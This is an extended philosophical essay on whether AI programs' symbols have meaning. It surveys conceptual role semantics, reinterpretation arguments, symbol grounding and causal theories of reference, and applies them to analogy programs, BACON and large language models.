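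Forbus and colleagues describe an experiment by Kotovsky and Gentner in which learning such a word helped children see that two patterns matched. Four-year-olds had to decide whether a black-grey-black pattern went with big-little-big or with big-big-little, and at first they did no better than chance. They could learn to see the match through intensive practice with one kind of pattern, or by learning words for higher-order patterns, such as "symmetry".

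A researcher could get the engine to make the same match by writing SYMMETRIC in both descriptions, but would have to recognise the symmetry in each new pattern and add the word again. A child who has learned what "symmetry" means can recognise it herself.

### Where the engine's descriptions come from now

Gentner and Forbus report that other programs now produce most of the engine's input, so much of that input has the kind of backing that "successor" has in Copycat. The trend had begun by 1998, when Forbus and colleagues noted that MAGI had used visual descriptions computed from drawings by another program.

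If one program describes thousands of drawings by the same procedure, researchers can't adjust the wording for each pair, which largely removes the suspicion that they shape each description to suit its analogy. They still choose the vocabulary, however, and if the program had no predicate for symmetry, the engine would miss symmetry as the untaught four-year-olds did.

When a program builds its own representations, we can also catch a wrong label without asking whoever wrote it. Suppose a mistake in the code of CogSketch, the drawing program, made it write ABOVE whenever one shape was below another. The engine would still match the same drawings, because the mistake would affect every description in the same way. But anyone could compare the output with a drawing and see that something was wrong. We might call the descriptions false, or say that the symbol now means "below" and has the wrong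 label. Either way, we would be judging the symbol by how the program uses it on drawings. With ATTRACTS(sun, planet), which a person typed in, we can only ask what that person had in mind.

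## The view that a symbol's links to other symbols give it meaning

According to conceptual role semantics, a symbol gets its meaning from how it is used, which includes applying it to new cases and drawing conclusions with it. For example, someone who hears that the lamp is above the table can infer that the table is below the lamp. The philosopher Ned Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, identifies a representation's meaning with its role in an agent's perception, thought and decision-making. He presents the theory as extending the older idea that a word's meaning is its use, so that "use" also covers what a symbol does inside a brain or a computer.

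The renaming test should not persuade anyone who holds this view, because consistent renaming leaves every link between symbols in place and so preserves whatever meaning they had. To find out how much a symbol means, we would have to look at what the program can infer with it, or cut some of its links and see what the program can no longer do.

### What a role consists of

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, illustrates such a role with the sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" if, for example, the sentence affects the system in these ways:

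- When the system also has FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
- When it has FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to write FELIX IS NOT A CAT.
- When it has the question whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for FELIX IS A CAT.

Only some of a symbol's effects belong to its conceptual role. Block compares this with the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on human dining but not any amusement they might give penguins. Similarly, if a program breaks ties alphabetically, the spelling of ATTRACTS affects the output, but this effect has nothing to do with inference.

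The Structure-Mapping Engine does badly by this standard. Its description of the solar system includes CAUSE(AND(s1, s2), s3), along with s1, s2 and s3. If we deleted s3, the statement that the planet revolves around the sun, the program would not infer it from the other three. It would not even infer s1 from AND(s1, s2). The program does use CAUSE and AND in matching and copying, but it applies the same general rules to every other relation, so ATTRACTS differs from REVOLVE-AROUND in little more than its position in a few lines.

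The symbol for the nucleus appears in only four statements, and the word "atom" is just the heading above them. On the conceptual role view, the program lacks the concept of an atom because its symbols have so few connections, and adding more would fix this. The name "specific heat" fits the number BACON stores for a liquid slightly better, since the program uses that number to find further laws. The names of PHINEAS's symbols fit better still, because the program has general rules about the physical world.

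### Which links count

If one person infers DANGEROUS from TIGER and another doesn't, most people would say that they mean the same thing by "tiger" but disagree about tigers. That is harder to say if the second person also refuses to infer ANIMAL, and Block offers no sharp line between the two cases.

Block objects that if only inferences that are true by definition count toward meaning, "cat" and "dog" have the same meaning. Both lead to "animal", and in practice ordinary information distinguishes them, such as that cats probably purr. If we count ordinary information too, every new fact changes the meaning of the symbols in it, and probably no two people share any concept exactly.

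Block suggests measuring how similar two meanings are instead of asking whether they are the same. This is a sensible way to describe ATTRACTS, which is linked to gravity in the solar system description and to opposite charges in the atom description, so its two roles overlap without being identical. If we change ATTRACTS to PULLS in the atom description only, PULLS takes over its role there. On the conceptual role view, the two should then count as close in meaning, although the engine does not treat them that way.

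Nobody has worked out how to measure this similarity, and Block admits that his theory is closer to a framework for a theory. He calls himself "far from a true believer".

### Adding the missing links

In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1978), the AI researcher Pat Hayes proposed giving symbols richer meaning by building a formal theory of everyday physical knowledge, large enough to cover most of what people take for granted about objects, liquids and movement. The overview *Naive Physics* explains that the aim was to describe the world as most people think about it, not as physicists do. Hayes believed that a symbol's meaning depends on the whole theory, so researchers had to write many axioms (statements the theory takes as true) and connect them densely.

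More axioms might help by narrowing what a symbol could mean. Suppose a theory's only axiom about the symbol G5 is that it stands for a substance. G5 could then mean water, milk, sand or granite. An axiom that G5 takes the shape of its container excludes granite, one that it wets whatever it touches excludes sand, and one that it is transparent excludes milk. Hayes hoped that a dense enough theory would leave little choice about what its symbols meant. Later researchers mostly formalised small areas of everyday physics, so nobody has tested this on the scale he had in mind.

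William Rapaport goes further in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, arguing that syntax is sufficient for the semantics a computer would need to understand language, contrary to what Searle concluded from the Chinese room. He calls this "syntactic semantics" and says that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions.

In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) also tells a story about himself that seems to fit the theory, although he tells it for another purpose. He once had to teach a spreadsheet program that he had never used. His teaching assistant told him to enter a number in one cell, a number in another and a formula in a third. He did so without knowing that he was adding, and understood only when she told him. The keystrokes were the same as before, but he could now connect the formula to what he already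 knew about addition. He had learned some of that by counting actual things, however, so the story doesn't show that connections between symbols would have been enough by themselves.

The largest attempt to supply the connections is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team set out to enter common sense by hand, and over the decades Cyc grew to millions of statements. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum explained the reasoning in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991). They argued that programs fail outside their speciality because they have no general knowledge, and that a program with enough of it could learn most of the rest by reading. Hofstadter's list of what a computer must know about water, from wetness to floating wood, contains the kind of facts Cyc was meant to hold.

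The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) that what a representation means depends on how a system uses it in particular circumstances, as a participant in the world, and that a store of general statements leaves this out. His objection would apply however many statements Lenat's team entered. Those statements can still be useful, because a program with a million facts about kitchens will draw conclusions that the Structure-Mapping Engine can't. But the objection raises the question of whether any number of statements could determine what those statements are about.

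### The same sentences about a teapot

There is a mathematical reason to think that they could not. Here is a small theory with three facts and one general rule:

```
1  HEAVIER(sun, planet)
2  ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
3  ORBITS(planet, sun)
4  For all x and y: if ORBITS(x, y), then ATTRACTS(y, x)
```

We normally take "sun" to stand for the sun and "planet" for, say, the Earth. Now let them stand for a teapot and a cup, and give each relation a new meaning by listing the pairs it holds of:

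| Symbol | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| sun | the sun | the teapot |
| planet | the Earth | the cup |
| HEAVIER | (sun, Earth) | (teapot, cup) |
| ATTRACTS | (sun, Earth), (Earth, sun) | (teapot, cup), (cup, teapot) |
| ORBITS | (Earth, sun) | (cup, teapot) |

All four statements are true of the teapot and the cup. The fourth is true because the only pair in ORBITS is (cup, teapot), and ATTRACTS holds of (teapot, cup), as the rule requires. ORBITS no longer refers to movement, but the four statements don't require it to.

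The method works for any set of statements. Let h pair each thing in the original domain with exactly one thing in the new one, leaving nothing over on either side. For each relation R, define a new relation R′ by

R′(h(x), h(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) holds.

Every simple statement then keeps its truth value. So does every statement built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "if", because its truth depends only on the truth of its parts. Statements with "for all" also keep their truth values, since each new thing has exactly one counterpart among the old ones. Adding more statements therefore does not make the reinterpretation any harder.

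Max Newman, a mathematician, used this reasoning in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of things can have any structure. If Russell had been right, we would learn almost nothing from physics except how many things there are. Russell conceded the point.

Hilary Putnam later applied the argument to language in *Models and Reality* (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In the book, he shows how to reinterpret "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing the sentence's truth value in any possible situation.

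Newman and Putnam reverse the renaming test by changing the things the strings stand for and keeping the strings the same. The program runs exactly as before in both cases, because its rules apply only to the strings.

If we reinterpret the objects that symbols stand for, we also have to reinterpret the relations between them. Rapaport discusses an example by Michael Rescorla in which a machine computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it prints 5, which is right in base 10. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. So if we reinterpret only the numerals, the machine's answer is wrong. To make it correct again, we would also have to reinterpret "greatest common divisor" as some strange relation that holds between 187, 26 and 5.

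### The atom as another interpretation

A teapot is an eccentric thing for "sun" to refer to, and the relations in the table are merely lists of pairs. But the atom analogy provides an alternative interpretation that nobody had to contrive. After the Structure-Mapping Engine has matched the two descriptions, these are the facts they have in common, with neutral names for the objects:

```
GREATER(MASS(k1), MASS(k2))
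ATTRACTS(k1, k2)
REVOLVE-AROUND(k2, k1)
```

These lines are true if k1 is the sun and k2 a planet. They are also true, in Rutherford's model, if k1 is a nucleus and k2 an electron. The one-to-one map h pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and this time the relations can keep their usual English meanings. If a program had only these lines, nothing in it would make them about astronomy rather than atomic physics. In general, the better an analogy is, the harder it is to determine from the shared statements alone which of the two subjects they are about.

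The full description of the solar system also includes the fact that the sun is hotter than the planet. A single electron has no temperature in the ordinary sense, so this fact excludes the atom if TEMPERATURE means temperature. But we could interpret TEMPERATURE as mass, and the statement would then be true of the atom, because the nucleus has more mass than the electron. The engine makes this substitution in its second-best mapping.

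Even if every word has its usual sense, the added fact leaves many candidates, because any star that is heavier and hotter than its planet fits. Listing all eight planets would exclude stars with fewer than eight, as well as hydrogen, which has one electron, but not oxygen, which has eight.

Hayes was therefore right that additional axioms remove candidates, but they do so only if we hold the meanings of some symbols fixed. In the earlier example, "transparent" excluded milk because we already knew what "transparent" meant. If we can reinterpret every symbol at once, an added axiom excludes little more than domains with the wrong number of things in them.

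### A chess game and a war

Jerry Fodor made a similar point about programs in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), the paper targeted AI in general and procedural semantics in particular, the idea that a sentence's meaning is a set of procedures. Following a suggestion by Georges Rey, Fodor imagined two programs, one that simulates the Six Day War and one for a game of chess. The machines running them would go through identical internal steps. People often retell this as one program with two uses, and Rapaport asks whether such a case involves one algorithm or two. On either description, nobody could tell from the steps whether the machine was simulating a war.

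The two interpretations also differ in kind. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* distinguishes a token's role within a system from what it refers to outside, and points out that chess pieces have only a role. A bishop is whatever moves as a bishop does. The conceptual role view may therefore give a complete account of meaning for the chess program. Soldiers are different, because a token could follow all the program's rules for soldiers even if no soldiers existed.

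Fodor stipulates that the two runs are identical but doesn't describe a program for which this would be true. Rapaport's real examples are more modest. One is a method for analysing X-ray images of crystals that also solves Sudoku puzzles, but only "with a few modifications". In another, from Rescorla, a machine doubles a row of strokes. The function it computes depends on how many strokes stand for a number, and textbooks commonly use three conventions. If n strokes stand for n, the machine computes 2n. If n + 1 strokes stand for n, it computes 2n + 1. If n is written with n + 1 strokes in inputs but n strokes in outputs, it computes 2n + 2.

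Coincidences like these are easy to find among small programs. A war simulation that kept track of fuel, weather, rumours and the price of bread would be very unlikely to match any game that people play. The mathematical argument guarantees that it would have other interpretations, but they would be like the teapot example.

### Only natural relations count

The philosopher David Lewis thought interpretations of the teapot kind were disqualified. Natural relations, such as having more mass, mark real similarities and differences in the world, but a list of pairs that somebody has drawn up does not. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis argued that the correct interpretation is the one that best combines making our statements true with assigning natural properties and relations to our words.

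Putnam anticipated proposals like this. He would say that "Words refer to natural relations" is itself a sentence, so we can reinterpret it along with all the others. Lewis replied that he was stating a condition that an interpretation must actually meet, not adding a sentence to the theory. Lewis seems to be right, since a rule against running in the corridor restricts how people may move, and they can't comply by redefining "running".

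His condition also explains why a patient reader could probably recover many of the names in Cyc if somebody scrambled them all. She would try sensible interpretations and never consider cherries as the meaning of "cat".

But naturalness doesn't determine a symbol's meaning when two natural interpretations fit, as with the sun and the nucleus. It also doesn't distinguish a relation from its converse. If "sun" in the four-line theory stands for the Earth, "planet" stands for the sun, HEAVIER means "is lighter than" and ORBITS means "is orbited by", all four lines are true, and being lighter is as natural a relation as being heavier. This interpretation would fail if the description had eight planets, because one body would have to orbit eight others.

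Lewis's condition makes Hayes's project more promising, because once it rules out the unnatural interpretations, dense axioms can exclude most of the natural alternatives. But links between symbols then don't determine meaning on their own, since meaning also depends on which relations in the world are natural. The condition also doesn't support the claim that the older programs had concepts, because their handful of statements fits far too many natural situations.

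### Symbols tied to input

Another reply is that some symbols are connected to things other than symbols. Gilbert Harman, whose version of the theory Block discusses, includes these connections in a concept's role. On his view, the concept of red gets its meaning partly from its involvement in perceiving red objects, and the concept of danger partly from how it affects action.

Tying symbols to sensors restricts how we can reinterpret them. If a camera determines when a program writes YELLOW, we can't interpret YELLOW as "made of wood". But we can still replace the sun with a lemon, since both are yellow, and adjust the other relations to match. More sensors would rule out the lemon, but they would do much less to restrict symbols like "electron", which stand for things that no camera detects.

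Block doubts that Harman's theory remains distinct after these additions. Suppose a planet is just like Earth except that its lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. A traveller from Earth lands in a lake there and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false. But the traveller's word is then involved in perceiving the other liquid, so Harman has to say that its role depends on the substance the traveller *normally* deals with. Block thinks adjustments like this turn the outer part of the role into an ordinary theory of reference.

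His own solution has two factors. The first is conceptual role, which lies entirely inside the person and explains behaviour. A man whose trousers are on fire will jump into a nearby pool if he believes it is water, and his double on the other planet will do the same with a pool of the other liquid. The second factor connects words to what they refer to, perhaps through a chain of causes.

This allows Block to answer an objection from the same paper by Fodor, who imagined a theory on which "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a certain library book. Fodor objected that the question would then not be about Napoleon. Block replies that conceptual role was never supposed to settle what a sentence is about. Fred Dretske made the same complaint by analogy with ice cream, which nobody can make without cream, however fast they turn the crank. Block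 agrees that his theory needs something besides conceptual role to settle what a sentence is about.

The reply protects the theory by giving up the claim that links between symbols are enough to make a symbol about something. Fodor went further and rejected every version of conceptual role semantics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* reports. He held that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure and get their content from informational relations to things in the environment.

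### How much reference does understanding need?

A defender of syntactic semantics could accept all of this and deny that it matters. Perhaps a system can understand a good deal without its symbols picking out only one subject. Rapaport tells an anecdote that supports this. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure they found difficult. He thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense to him in those terms. He told them the solution, and they understood it as chemistry.

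De Bruijn understood enough about the chemists' problem to solve it. The four people who found Kepler's formula in unlabelled columns understood how the two quantities were related. So it would be unreasonable to insist that a system understands nothing until it has a unique subject matter.

De Bruijn still had lattices in mind, however, so his symbols were about something. He also lacked knowledge a chemist would regard as basic, such as which substance to put in a test tube to check the answer. If the chemists had added that the molecule smelled of almonds, he would have discovered his mistake.

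The reply therefore works best for words like "successor" and "bishop", where knowing the pattern is most of what there is to know. It is less convincing for "atom" and "planet", since we also want to say that someone who understands these words can have false beliefs about atoms and planets. A theory that fits two subjects equally well can be true of one and false of the other. If astronomers discovered that the Earth doesn't orbit the sun, we could not tell from the links between the symbols whether ORBITS(planet, sun) was a mistake or a correct statement about an electron.

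## The view that a symbol must be connected to what it stands for

If ORBITS(planet, sun) could be read as either a false statement about the sun or a true one about an electron, the obvious remedy is to connect the symbol for the sun to the sun itself. This connection counts as grounding only if it doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, such as the researcher who typed the line. It is hard to say what kind of connection would be enough.

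### The Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asks how the interpretation of a system's symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of characters and finds other strings, looks those up and finds more, and never learns what any of them stands for. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, even if she also had all of Chinese literature. A program that only manipulates symbols is in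 the same position as the first-language learner.

In a footnote, Harnad suggests that researchers should perhaps train their computers in Chinese code to avoid reading too much into the results. This is the same precaution as McDermott's G0034. Harnad doubts it would work, because the tasks are so simple that people would probably decipher the code.

A dictionary is much more useful to someone who already knows a few of the words. Suppose it defines "horse" as an animal with a mane, and "mane" as the long hair on a horse's neck. These definitions are circular for a reader who knows neither word, but someone who has learned "horse" by seeing horses can work out "mane". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a whole dictionary as a network of such definitions and examines how many words a reader must learn by other means before they can learn the rest from definitions.

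### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad proposes that a few symbols are based on the senses and the others are built from those few. He starts with two abilities. People can discriminate, which means judging whether two things look the same and how much they differ. They can also identify things, for example by giving all horses one name and not using it for donkeys.

Harnad proposes that a system discriminates between objects using *iconic representations*, internal copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses. The system can lay one copy over another and measure how much they differ. It can't use these copies to identify horses, because the copies are too numerous and blend into one another. To identify horses, it needs a *categorical representation*, a filter that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might confuse with them. Some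 filters may be innate, but Harnad thinks that people learn most of them and that a neural network could learn them from examples and feedback.

The name attached to such a filter is an elementary symbol. If "horse" and "stripes" both have filters, the system can form a new symbol:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes, but had never seen a zebra, could identify the first one she met if she had been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Harnad thinks the rest of a language's vocabulary can be grounded in the same way.

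Renaming "horse" as G17 throughout such a system would change nothing, since G17 would still be attached to the filter for horses and a zebra would be G17 with stripes. But if an engineer kept the names and attached "horse" to the filter for donkeys, the system would start looking for striped donkeys. The Structure-Mapping Engine has no such filters.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that Harnad has only linked one representation to another inside the same system. That leaves unexplained what makes the sensory representation about horses. Harnad himself says that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. He relies on a causal connection from the horse to the senses, and from there to the changes that past dealings with horses have left in the system. But a causal connection isn't enough, because everything has causes and most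 effects aren't about them.

### How a symbol can be wrong

A symbol must be able to misrepresent things, unlike smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it. Suppose a person has a mental symbol, HORSE, and a cow triggers it on a dark night. The person has made a mistake. But if HORSE stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for anything that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, and the person was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan offer different solutions.

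In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske said that a signal carries the information that a thing is a horse only if the probability that it is a horse, given the signal, is 1. By this definition a signal can't carry false information, so he had to explain error another way. He first suggested that the mental symbol HORSE gets its meaning during a period of training, after which cows can trigger it wrongly. Fodor replied that a cow on a dark night would have triggered it during training too, if one had come along. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske appealed to functions instead. A state represents horses if it has the function of indicating them, and it can acquire this function when a creature learns to act on the state because it indicates horses.

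Fodor wanted an account that didn't depend on history. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he proposed that cows trigger the symbol HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but horses would still trigger it even if cows didn't. On his account, this one-way dependence makes the symbol about horses rather than cows.

Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains what a representation stands for by looking at whoever uses it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. The slap is about danger because diving at such slaps helped beavers survive when there was danger. This would be true even if most slaps were false alarms, so Millikan doesn't require the reliability that Dretske's first definition did.

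Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers now largely agree that representation involves a causal connection that carries information and a history of selection or learning that gives the representing state a function. Their example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex that fire at edges. Evolution selected them for detecting edges, so they misrepresent when they fire and there is no edge. Fodor rejected the appeal to selection, and those who accept it still have to say exactly what the function is. A frog snaps at flies, and also at small pellets flicked past it. Its signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", because these nearly always went together in the ponds where frogs evolved.

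### BACON with a keyboard and with a telescope

The researchers invented the three planets in BACON.1's table. No planet caused those numbers, so on any causal account they are not about planets. BACON.4 received real figures. If Mars took longer to orbit the sun, astronomers would have measured a longer period and somebody would have typed a larger number. BACON.4's number for Mars therefore carries information about Mars, although the program handles both tables in the same way.

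Suppose the typist enters 867 days for Mars instead of 687. D³/P² for Mars then falls from about 7.50 millionths to 4.71, and the law no longer fits. The entry is wrong about Mars, but only because somebody compiled the column to record planets' periods. On Dretske's later account or Millikan's, the number needs a function, which here comes from people. Fodor's condition is closer to being met, since the typist hits the wrong keys only while copying the right figure. But this dependence requires a person who knows what the column is for, and grounding was supposed to remove the need for such a person.

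Now suppose that the numbers come from a camera on a telescope. Jupiter's four large moons are easier to measure than the planets, because an observer can see how far each one moves from Jupiter and how long its orbit takes. With distance D in multiples of Jupiter's radius and period P in days, D³/P² is about 65.6 for all four. Renaming the moons k1 to k4 would not change this. If the telescope were turned to Saturn and the names were kept, the program would find a different constant, about 32.8 in multiples of Saturn's radius. Moving the telescope would not change the typed table.

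With the telescope, nobody has to type in the positions, but the program still has no way to be wrong. Suppose it records the position of a faint background star as that of Callisto, the outermost of the four moons. The record could be false of Callisto or true of a point of light near Jupiter, and Fodor's test doesn't seem to favour the moon. A filter that rejected stationary points of light would remove the star and leave the moons, while one that rejected moving points would do the opposite, so neither connection depends on the other. We could say that the engineers built the device to measure moons, but then its function comes from them.

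It would help if the program could detect its mistakes. Suppose it used its law to predict where Callisto will be tomorrow, and changed its method of picking out moons whenever a prediction failed. If it had mistaken the star for Callisto, the prediction would fail because the star would not be where Callisto should be. After many such corrections, the program would be using its current method because that method had kept track of moons. On Dretske's later account, and probably on Millikan's, its symbol would then have the function of indicating a moon, and recording the star would be an error. The feedback contributes more to this result than the telescope does. BACON had neither, but a programmer could add both without changing its three rules.

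### Meaning that the designers supply

Engineers would still have chosen Jupiter, built the camera and made the program revise its method after failed predictions, so they may have supplied the meaning themselves. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a strict standard called the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, the designers must not build any meaning into the system, and nobody who already has meanings may add it from outside later. The system may have its own capacities for computing and perceiving, as long as these don't already involve meaning.

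Taddeo and Floridi examined eight solutions proposed in the previous fifteen years and found that all of them broke the condition. They tested Harnad's solution by imagining a robot with a video camera and neural networks, and asking where it would get a category such as "quadruped animal". If people train the networks with chosen examples and corrections, the category comes from those people. If a network instead groups its inputs without being given the answers, its designers still have to build in some bias towards certain features, and somebody then has to check whether the groups make sense.

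The point about checking is weak, because a teacher who marks a pupil's sums hasn't done them for her. The points about training and bias are better, but they apply equally to children. A parent trains a child with chosen examples and feedback by pointing at a horse, saying "horse", and correcting her when she uses the word for a cow. She also starts with a visual system that evolution has tuned to edges. Either her edge-detecting neurons are about edges, in which case she has meaning built in, or they are only perceptual equipment, in which case the network's built-in biases should count as equipment too.

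Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing can meet the condition, not even the solution Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. The condition seems more reasonable as a rule for explaining how meaning first arose, since an explanation that assumes meaning would be circular. Natural selection can satisfy that rule because it did not depend on any existing meanings.

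It is a mistake to require this of each individual, because a symbol can get its meaning from somebody without needing that person to keep it. The knot in the handkerchief is about the dentist only while somebody takes it that way. But the child can still recognise a horse when her parents are out of the room, and the moon-tracking program would keep correcting itself without its engineers. Help from designers therefore doesn't show that a symbol is ungrounded, although it is a good reason to check what the system does without them.

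### Words for things that nobody can see

Harnad holds that a grounded system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Hardly anyone can do this for atoms, because people can't see them and most learn the word from a teacher or a book.

Harnad could reply that "atom" is like "zebra", a combination of simpler symbols such as "tiny" and "part". But people can be wrong about which symbols to combine. John Dalton, who revived the atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, thought atoms were indivisible. If "atom" had meant "indivisible particle of an element", the physicists who later split one would have shown that there were no atoms. Instead, we say that Dalton was wrong about atoms. Similarly, electrons don't circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, yet we take the Structure-Mapping Engine's description to be a false account of the atom,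 not a true account of something else.

Instruments allow causal theories to apply to atoms to some extent. If BACON.4 is given real weighings, the number 16 it attaches to oxygen depends on how heavy oxygen atoms are, because heavier atoms would have produced different weighings. The engine's symbol for the nucleus isn't based on any such measurement, and most people who use the word "atom" have never measured one either.

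Hilary Putnam explained in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) how people can refer to things they can't identify. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other English speakers who could tell them apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Fodor later compared consulting an expert to using an instrument. Someone who asks a botanist before calling a tree an elm makes her use of the word depend on elms, much as a chemist with litmus paper makes her use of "acid" depend on acids.

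The engine's word "nucleus" came from researchers, who had it from physicists, but that may not be enough for a program to borrow reference in this way. A parrot that picks up "nucleus" from a physicist borrows only the sound. Saul Kripke, who gave a similar account of proper names, required the new speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Speakers usually show this intention in some way. For example, someone who has called a beech an elm will take it back when a botanist corrects her. The engine can't ask what "nucleus" means or accept a correction, so it seems closer to the parrot.

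Borrowing is also the only source of meaning discussed so far for which a symbol's label could matter. People borrow reference through a public word, and a woman who remembered "G17" instead of "elm" could get no help from a botanist. A renamed symbol might therefore lose its reference even though the program ran exactly as before. It would be odd to say this of the engine, which never used the word "nucleus" to learn anything from anybody. It is more plausible for a program that converses in English, because it reads and prints words whose use other speakers can correct.

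### Simon and Eisenstadt's case for understanding

Herbert Simon, one of BACON's makers, thought that some programs' symbols were already connected in the right way to what they stand for. He and Stuart Eisenstadt argued for this in *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002), a reply to Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, they conceded that a program could hold a convincing conversation without understanding it. But they argued that a computer can be programmed to satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding, and they considered the evidence for this overwhelming.

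They took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap the idea that to understand a word is to have an *intension* for it, something that determines which things the word applies to. In their view, programs acquire intensions by associating words with the things they denote, "as detected through sensory stimuli". Anyone can inspect a program to see whether it uses such an intension, so they thought it was easier to show that a machine understands than that a person does.

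By this standard Copycat has an intension for "successor", because it has a procedure that picks out pairs of neighbouring letters. The Structure-Mapping Engine has none for ATTRACTS, and Simon's own program BACON has none for "period" when somebody types in the numbers. Simon's argument therefore doesn't show that every program whose symbols have English names understands those words.

Rapaport, reviewing the book containing the chapter, was sympathetic but underwhelmed. Simon and Eisenstadt proposed tests such as translating and answering questions, but their three programs each implemented only part of a theory of understanding language. Rapaport still called this progress. A separate objection is that inspecting a program can show that it uses a procedure to apply a word, but whether this amounts to understanding depends on how understanding is defined. Simon and Eisenstadt admitted that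 nobody could settle the question without a definition, so a critic who rejects theirs can accept everything they report about the programs without conceding that the programs understand language.

### Models that learn from text

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. A basic model has no camera and never handles anything, so it seems to be in the position of Harnad's learner, but with all of Chinese literature instead of just a dictionary.

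Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this objection in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never come across a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" doesn't seem to be about coconuts. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the change, which means good answers alone can't settle whether the octopus's signals are about coconuts.

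Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that a model needs reference to have meanings. They hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, so we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another and can't rule out meaning because of what the model was trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, illustrates the position with "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which aren't based directly on perception. The view explains how a model could distinguish "atom" from "molecule", but the same network of relations could still be reinterpreted as being about other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something outside the network has to make it about our world.

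Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models have this connection to the world. Their training text carries information about the world because people who dealt with the world wrote it. It is harder to say what would count as an error. A model that has only learned to predict text succeeds when it continues a medieval treatise with the claim that the sun goes round the Earth, so its mistakes seem to be about text rather than the world.

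Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that further training can change this, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If the judges prefer true answers, training will tend to keep the internal states that help produce them. Those states would then have a history like the one that gives the edge-detecting neurons their function, and a false answer could mean that the states had failed to perform their own function. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such a model's states can be about things in the world, not that the model understands anything.

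Their argument meets the requirement that a symbol can be wrong, but it does not solve the frog's problem. The judges reward a falsehood they all believe as much as a truth, so the function might be to report what people believe. Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as rewards for predictions that come true, would narrow down what the function is.

They think adding a camera would not be enough. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The model would link the word "football" to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a text model, it would still have learned from records of other people's dealings with the world, although these records would contain much more information. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient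 for reference.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because they belong to a community in which these words have a history of use. A model trained on that community's writings may borrow the words' reference in much the same way.

Putnam would have resisted this argument. In *Reason, Truth and History* he considered machines that could only exchange text, and said that two of them could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. But two historians could also go on discussing Napoleon without noticing that every trace of him had vanished, and their words would still be about him because of where they got them. The real gap in the argument is Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a word as others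 do. A conversational model will often withdraw a claim about elms when corrected, which the engine can't do, but the two sides disagree about whether this shows such an intention or only a learned pattern of apologising.

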